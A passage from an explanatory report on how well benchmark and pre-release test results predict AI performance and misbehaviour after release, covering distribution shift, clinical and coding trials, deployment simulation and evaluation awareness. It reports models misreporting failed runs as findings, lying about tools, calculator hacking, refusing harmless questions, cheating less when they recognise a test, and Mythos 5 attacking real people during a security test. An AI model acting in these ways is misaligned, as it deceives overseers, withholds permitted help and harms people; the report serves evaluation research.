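| 4 | 94% | 1.55 | ? | ? |

The line is

probit(plant accuracy) = 0.8 × probit(test accuracy) − 0.2

For version 4 this gives 0.8 × 1.55 − 0.2 = 1.04, or 85% accuracy. The company should expect version 4 to be more accurate than version 3 in the plants, but to make two and a half times as many errors there as in the test. Real results would scatter around the line. If they typically missed it by 0.1 on the probit scale, a rough 95% range for version 4 would be 80% to 89%, and wider still because the line is fitted to only three versions.

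The forecast also assumes that the plants haven't changed and that version 4 is the same kind of model as its predecessors. The second assumption is wrong more often than it used to be, because developers now usually start from a large model pretrained on much broader data, whereas most of the models in Miller and colleagues' plots had learned from a single dataset. Some pretrained models in the 2021 experiments followed the same line as models trained from scratch, but in a test with wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models followed a different one. If version 4 were the company's first to use a pretrained model, the results of versions 1 to 3 could be misleading.

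The broad pattern also seems to hold for language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes that language models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data. It controls for that effect to test whether good results on one unfamiliar test still go with good results on others.

### Datasets that break the line

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts of the kind that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras and users. These are the results for half of them, from the standard models of the time:

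| Task | Comparison | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue on slides | New hospital | 93% | 70% |
| Find ears of wheat in photographs | New continent | 63% | 50% |
| Complete a line of computer code | New software projects | 75% | 68% |
| Detect toxic comments | Average, then worst demographic group | 92% | 56% |
| Judge the tone of product reviews | Average, then user at the 10th percentile | 72% | 54% |

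The last two rows show how far a model's performance can fall below its average for the people it works worst for, even without a new place or time.

Koh and colleagues compared two models on the same North American wheat images. One had trained on images from Europe, and the other had also trained on images from North America. The 14-point gap between them is what the first model lost by not having seen such fields. Comparing the first model's scores in Europe and North America would not have isolated this loss, because wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the ears harder for any model to tell apart.

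These drops are larger than a developer should normally expect, because Koh and colleagues only accepted datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including recognizing objects from a car in new locations and judging restaurant reviews written by new users.

On the tumour slides, test accuracy did not even predict how the models would rank at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The linear fit was also weak for small photographs with random noise added, explaining only 44% of the variation.

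The model that scores higher on a test set can score lower on different data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to label any animal on grass a cow. Suppose that 95% of the animals in a test set stand on their usual background. Model A identifies animals by shape and is right 90% of the time on any background. Model B uses only the background and scores 95%. At a new site where 60% of the animals stand on their usual background, A still scores 90% but B scores 60%, so a developer who released B because of its test score would have chosen the less accurate model for that site.

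Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals of this kind in several real datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that wrong labels in the data combined with many irrelevant inputs can be enough to cause a reversal, even without a shortcut as crude as model B's. A model can use irrelevant inputs to memorise the wrong labels, which may reduce its accuracy only a little until those inputs change.

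Such reversals may be more common than the many straight lines in published results suggest. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that popular datasets show a line because they don't include the harmful kind of shift. If the cows in the second test set also stand on grass, model B scores higher on both sets, and accuracy on the first appears to predict accuracy on the second. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that a line for a whole dataset can hide groups of cases that don't follow it. They used a program to search for such groups and found them in widely used datasets. Any search of this kind will find some groups by chance, but the cases in these groups had recognisable features in common, which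 makes chance a less likely explanation.

The lines still describe the data that produced them, but this criticism limits what a developer can infer from them about a different field. The pneumonia model that had learned to recognise the hospital would have appeared accurate in any test where the same hospitals supplied the same mix of patients. A developer who suspects a shortcut needs test cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as cows on sand.

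### Models that tie on the test

Models trained on the same data all tend to learn a shortcut if it improves the test score. But they can also differ in ways that the score does not reflect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the test. The model a developer gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data.

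One example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. It used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, using three network designs with five random seeds each. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value over all alert thresholds.

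The researchers then altered the test records in two ways that should matter little to a model that relies on the patient's physiology. They changed the time of day at which everything had happened, and they deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Doctors order routine tests in the morning and extra ones when they are worried, so a model can learn to read the doctors' habits instead of the patient's blood. The overall scores fell by only about a point. Individual warnings changed much more, as a comparison of two versions that differed only in their seed shows. These are the results for records moved from the early morning to the evening:

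| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that disappeared | 1,700 | 1,663 | 646 |
| Warnings that appeared | 396 | 499 | 76 |

The two versions lost almost the same number of warnings, but more than 60% of the warnings lost by each version were not lost by the other. A hospital that moved its blood tests to the evening might therefore miss different patients depending on an arbitrarily chosen number. The experiment probably overstates the models' reliance on habits, since the deleted blood tests also contain some real information about a patient's health. But that can't explain why the two versions reacted so differently to the same altered records.

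The dependence on the time of day was also unnecessary. A version trained without that input scored 36.8 on the ordinary test, slightly above all 15 of the others. However, the researchers could still recover the time of day from this version's internal state with 85% accuracy, so removing the input did not fully remove the information.

Image models show the same effect on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard model on ImageNet with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. The copies that did best on the ordinary test did not reliably do best on the pixelated one.

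This is compatible with accuracy on the line. Recht and colleagues' models ranged from 21% to 83% on the old test, and a 20-point difference in accuracy outweighs the effects of a random seed, while a difference of a tenth of a point between copies of a model does not. Many release decisions are between models with similar accuracy, where the lines are least useful.

Stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual cases, can reveal differences between models that score the same on the ordinary test. But each stress test covers only the weakness it was designed to detect. Among 100 copies of the language model BERT with nearly equal scores on a standard reasoning test, results on one stress test mostly predicted results on another only weakly. The models in these experiments are now old, but the problem occurs because many different models can do well on the same test, and that does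 not depend on the models' age.

### Estimating field accuracy without labels

After release, a developer usually has plenty of field data but few correct answers to check the system against. Two methods from 2022 estimate accuracy from unlabelled field data and a labelled test set.

The first uses agreement between models, which is how often two models give the same answer. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. Suppose versions 2 and 3 of the waste-sorting software agree on 88% of test items but only 77% of items at a new plant, and versions 1 and 2 agree on 82% and 70%. These pairs lie close to the line in the earlier example, so the company can forecast about 85% accuracy for version 4 at the new plant without labelling any items there.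 If the pairs are scattered, the company should not trust the forecast.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence, a method that needs only one model and uses the confidence score the model attaches to each answer. Version 4 gets 94% of test items right, so the company finds the confidence level that 94% of test items exceed. If that level is 0.6, and 85% of the items at the new plant exceed it, the estimated accuracy there is 85%. On image datasets and data from WILDS, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

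Both methods assume that the signs of error in the test are also the signs of error in the field. Three kinds of change break that assumption:

- The right answers change but the inputs don't. If a plant decides that plastic-coated cups no longer count as paper, the camera images, the confidence scores and the agreement between versions all stay the same. With cups making up a tenth of the items, accuracy could fall by almost 10 points while both estimates stayed at 85%. No method that uses only unlabelled data can detect this.
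- The models share a shortcut. Disagreement reveals differences that come from the seed, but models that all rely on the background will agree with one another about a cow on sand, and all be wrong.
- The model becomes overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Average thresholded confidence then counts wrong answers as right ones.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are weak because they rely only on the outputs of the model under test, which become less trustworthy as the data shift. It proposes also using a separate, broadly trained model. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) use only the original model, but they work from the raw scores it converts into confidence, because the conversion discards information. Their estimates were more accurate than confidence-based ones on image, language and network data.

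Language models are harder to assess this way because their answers can be long. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) adapts the approach to nine language models answering science and mathematics questions. It trains a small program on a few labelled tests to judge from the model's word-by-word uncertainty whether an answer is correct, then averages those judgements over an unlabelled test to estimate accuracy. These questions have short answers that a program can check. For long answers, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that several uncertainty measures that need no labelled examples did little better than chance at spotting errors in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, two models from 2024. Average confidence can't be used to estimate accuracy if a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

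A small labelled sample from the field avoids all these assumptions. If the company checks 200 randomly chosen items at the new plant and finds 85% sorted correctly, the margin of error is about 5 points. That is precise enough to show when a forecast is badly wrong, including one that missed the change in the rule about cups.

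## Do benchmark scores predict results when people use the system?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it usually tests an AI system alone. When a person uses the system, the result also depends on what they ask, whether they understand the answer and what they do with it. A high score shows that the system can help people, but it poorly predicts how much the system will help in practice.

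Suppose a tax chatbot answers 96% of questions correctly when they contain all the relevant facts, as the benchmark's questions do. In use, only 80% of people mention the fact that decides their case, and the chatbot misleads the rest. Of those who get a correct answer, 90% fill in the form correctly. So 69% of people end up with a correct form (0.96 × 0.80 × 0.90). A model that scored 99% on the benchmark would raise this to 71%. If the original chatbot instead asked for the deciding fact, and 95% of all users gave it, 82% would end up with a correct form, with no change in the benchmark score.

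People can also catch a system's mistakes, and some would have filled in the form correctly without help. To measure the benefit, a developer has to compare people who have the system with people who don't.

The problem is older than chatbots. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) draws lessons from about 150 customer-facing models at the travel site Booking.com. Machine learning benefited the company, but gains in offline metrics, which developers calculate from stored data, did not track gains with customers. One reason, according to the website Machine Learning at Scale, is that beyond a certain point a better model adds no business value. If a site already shows a traveller a suitable hotel near the top of the list, predicting their favourite more exactly may not produce another booking.

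### An assistant in Nairobi clinics

At Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers a language-model assistant that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. Penda's reviewers audited 100 cases, gave 85 of the assistant's responses a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But the officers used the assistant in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

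Penda then built a second version, AI Consult, which automatically sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The officer then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that they can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before going on but can still overrule.

Much of the work went into problems that a benchmark of medical knowledge would not cover. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Red alerts about missing details of the patient's history were so frequent that Penda relaxed the rule for them. Responses slowed when many officers used the tool at once, and engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.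 Penda also chose speed over the better answers of slower reasoning models, so the model with the highest benchmark score might have made a worse assistant.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the result over nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of the officers at each clinic access to the tool. Doctors who did not know which officers had it then judged the notes from a random sample of visits. These are the reductions in errors among officers with the tool:

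| Kind of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Between the two periods, Penda started coaching officers individually, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each officer how often they left a red alert unresolved. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share later fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the software recorded alerts but didn't display them.

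Coaching is a likely reason for the larger benefit, but Penda was also still adjusting the prompts and fixing the slow responses during the first month. The confidence intervals for the reduction in treatment errors also overlap, ranging from −3% to 11% in the first month and from 7% to 18% afterwards.

Error rates remained high with the tool. The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, but random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a benefit rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the doctors judged written notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, which could make care look better than it was. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

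### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than four in ten. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The main outcome in a later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The medical reference service epocrates reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI support and 2.0% in the group without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. Yet reviewers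 who did not know which group a patient was in again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also reports better decisions without a significant change in short-term outcomes.

The trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm, because there were only about 200 treatment failures. A rough calculation, which ignores the similarity between patients of the same officer, puts the effect between a fall in failures of about a fifth and a rise of about two-fifths. If a 13% reduction in treatment errors had reduced failures by the same proportion, the trial would probably not have detected the difference. The true effect may be smaller than 13%, because many primary care patients recover even if their treatment is wrong.

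### Programmers who thought they were faster

Users' impressions are not a safe substitute for measuring the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

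The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

By contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated from an earlier trial of 96 Google engineers that AI tools made them about 21% faster on a complex task, although the confidence interval was wide. The participants, tools and tasks all differed, so the two trials don't contradict each other. One plausible explanation for the different results is that AI helps people less when they already know a project well. Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming that their figure applies to other tools or later years.

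Many coding benchmarks use automated tests to score code, and these tests check only what the code does when it runs. The people who maintain a project also have to read the code and keep it working for years, so they may reject a change that passes every test. Becker and colleagues include the projects' quality standards among 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown.

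All 36 clinicians in Nairobi who had AI Consult and answered a survey said it had improved the quality of their care, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. Doctors' ratings of the clinicians' notes partly support this view, but patient outcomes so far do not.

### What current models do with real work

All of these trials tested models from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much more capable, so neither the 19% slowdown nor the 13% reduction in treatment errors is a good estimate of their effects. Most of the newer evidence comes from giving models whole jobs and judging the work by an employer's standards.

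The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the criteria it uses for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

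Some of the failures were hard to spot from the finished product. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who didn't check the set-up could have believed.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

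The index may still be a fair guide to which model is better. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October, when it was also one of the two best models at Epoch's tasks. The index doesn't show whether a model is good enough to work unsupervised. Epoch's results cover only 11 tasks at one organisation, and they slightly understate what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

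### Right once and right every time

A small error rate can make a system unsuitable for unsupervised work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 96% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete the whole job correctly about 66% of the time.

Google researchers measured this kind of loss on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and put each question to 18 models six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 of four tries at each question in a group. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The stricter measure also separated models that looked similar:

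| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of the gap for the Claude models comes from refusals to answer harmless questions. Without its refusals, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on the stricter measure.

These percentages would be higher on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and the models had no tools such as a program for checking their work. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions in the groups correctly, but all four people who tried a question got it right on only 63% of the questions. The strict measure suits a system that will do the same job thousands of times with nobody checking. For a person who reads each answer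 before using it, the single-try figure is more relevant.

Most of the best five models' errors were probably repeatable, so asking the same question again would seldom fix them. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its errors at random would get all 16 tries right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered among the groups, and never failed any others, the figure would be about 89% (0.97⁴). The best five models averaged 86%, which is close to the second figure.

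Those repeatable errors are easy to miss in testing because a model that fails one question often passes the others in its group. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. An acceptance test that happened to use one of those three versions instead would have given most of the models full marks on the puzzle.

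## Can a developer forecast how often a released chatbot will misbehave?

A developer can forecast the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour to within a factor of two by running a new chatbot on real conversations before release. In the fullest direct test of this method, OpenAI researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and then measured them in use. Most of the forecasts were close, but on average they were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, and one was far too low.

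An ordinary benchmark has too few questions to estimate how often a rare failure will occur. Even if the questions were a fair sample of what users ask, a failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies would turn up only about once in 2,900 questions.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
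2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another AI model grade every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. Fix the forecasts and the grading instructions.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

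Eleven of the 20 tracked kinds of misbehavior are forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The GPT-5.4 forecasts started from conversations with GPT-5.2, and the outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. The researchers also applied the method in hindsight to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for those groups.

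Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases, the forecast and the outcome will both be half the true rate and still agree. Some of the grading also depends on the reasoning the models write before they answer. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. A future model that wrote down less of its reasoning could get a lower measured rate without behaving any better.

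### How close the forecasts came

These are seven of the 20 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
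| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where lying about tools more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases, so a true rate of 10 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two.

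The other five were all too low. This could be chance with so few examples, but underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when the pass mark is a ceiling. If OpenAI had required fewer than 20 cases of encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed on its forecast of 10.6 and then exceeded the ceiling by more than 50% after release.

OpenAI usually tests for forbidden content with difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It uses the results for launch decisions and in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases, there were only 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%).

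Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties, because none of the models produced extremist content on those prompts and the test could not show a change. Without the ties, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven out of ten. For GPT-5.4 alone, counting small changes too, each method got seven out of nine right. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem.

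Difficult prompts are likely to give worse forecasts because they cover the situations in which older models failed, and a new model can get worse in those while improving elsewhere. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. GPT-5.1's failure rate on these prompts was about 200 times its rate in use. To turn such scores into forecasts for GPT-5.4, the researchers had to fit a separate line for each kind of misbehaviour, using only three earlier models.

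### The forecast that nothing will change

Over the three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold difference counts the same. Much of that correlation arises because some failures are always common and others always rare. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecasts gives 0.87.

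Much of the simulation's poor performance comes from calculator hacking, the behavior it predicted least accurately. Without calculator hacking, the correlations are 0.95 for the simulation and 0.88 for the old rates.

The researchers had registered a stricter comparison in advance. For each kind of misbehaviour, they scored a forecast rate p against the K cases flagged among N real replies:

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

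The loss is high if the observed count would be surprising at the forecast rate p, and on average it is lowest when p is the true rate. The same proportional error adds more to the loss for a common failure than for a rare one. The researchers averaged the difference in loss between the simulation and the other method over all kinds of misbehaviour. The p-value is the share of random flips of the differences' signs that would favour the simulation at least as much as the observed average did.

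They ended up with three versions of the result:

| Forecasts | Simulation better than no change | Simulation better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 kinds (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, revised before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Between the first two versions, the researchers made the replay more realistic. They registered the new forecasts on April 20, a day before they first looked at the outcomes, so they could not have adjusted the method to fit them. But GPT-5.4 was already public by then, so only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release it.

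After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They therefore say that the final comparison between the simulation and difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

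A developer already knows how often the current model misbehaves, so it can forecast no change without running a simulation. A simulation is useful only if it is more accurate than that forecast. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

Nobody knows before release which failures will change, and a large predicted change doesn't reliably identify them. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from the current model's real rate by 1.5-fold or more, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction for only five of them. In the other three cases (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted an improvement but the problem got worse.

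Comparing two simulated rates works better than comparing a simulated rate with an observed one, because a constant error in the replay then cancels out. In use, GPT-5.2 produced 56.0 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 produced slightly more, at 63.4. The simulation had forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and comparing that with GPT-5.2's observed rate wrongly suggests a large improvement. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, its rate was only 37.6, so the replay underestimated harassment for both models and showed hardly any difference between them. The researchers' results for predicting the direction of change use this kind of comparison between simulated rates, which is one reason they can be good even when the forecast rates are inaccurate.

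### How calculator hacking was missed

In calculator hacking, a chatbot uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated search found it, so OpenAI would have had a warning. This is encouraging evidence that the search can find new problems, but it is limited to a single behaviour that was fairly common.

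The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low for sampling error to explain. If the replay used about 200,000 conversations, the number collected from GPT-5.2, the forecast was based on about three cases of misbehavior, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

The remaining explanations are that users' conversations had changed or that the replay differed from the real service. The researchers separated the two by measuring GPT-5.4 in three ways:

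- A: its rate in replies to GPT-5.2's old conversations, which is the forecast
- B: its rate when it replayed its own real conversations, collected after release
- C: its rate in actual use

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

B/A measures the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the replay software are the same in both. C/B measures the effect of the replay, because the conversations come from the same period of use. For calculator hacking, C/A is about 21. With a perfect replay, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5) in the calculator-hacking error.

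The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the system that serves users. They have since corrected this. The difference may have especially affected calculator hacking because that behavior depends on how the model uses a tool. The two ratios can also have opposite effects, so a forecast may be accurate only because two errors cancelled.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can check for replay errors by having the current model replay its own past conversations and comparing the resulting rates of misbehavior with its real ones. This check would have revealed a problem in the harassment figures for GPT-5.2.

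Changes in the conversations are harder to foresee. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have been a better choice. Even recent conversations can't include requests that users will make only once a new feature exists. The method also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers need other tests for the rarest failures, which may also be the worst.

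### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. It can make any forecast based on tests too optimistic, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will behave worse after release. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because the model sees what a real user wrote.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want:

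| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 1–29% |

The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution". In real use, most of its false alarms seemed to involve students' assignments or people trying out the chatbot. The model's mentions of being tested were less common in the simulation than in real use. A reply in the online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises, which are more common in real use, make a model suspicious.

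The way OpenAI selected the difficult prompts is the more likely reason they predicted poorly. Evaluation awareness does not explain it, because these prompts also come from real conversations and so should be hard to recognise as tests.

Newer models seem to consider whether they are being tested much more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2, which come from different tests and measures. A model that considers the possibility may also reject it or behave no differently.

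Written remarks can also miss some of a model's awareness of being evaluated, as Anthropic found with an earlier model, Mythos 5, which did not always put that awareness into words. To look for unspoken awareness in Mythos 5.2, the company examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for another recent model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results without such an estimate.

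The direct way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without a cue that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task built to tempt models into cheating. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If real use resembles the version without the sentence, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating about fivefold, while the same test would be nearly accurate for Fable 5.1.

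The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, and comes from one artificial task. The sentence might also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome, which is different from the model working out for itself that it was in a test. But the result shows that two models can differ greatly in how much a cue affects them, so a developer would need to repeat the experiment for each new model.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model suspects that the situation isn't real. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would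 harm real people. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss a failure just because the model called the situation a simulation, although good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.

### Forecasts from public conversations

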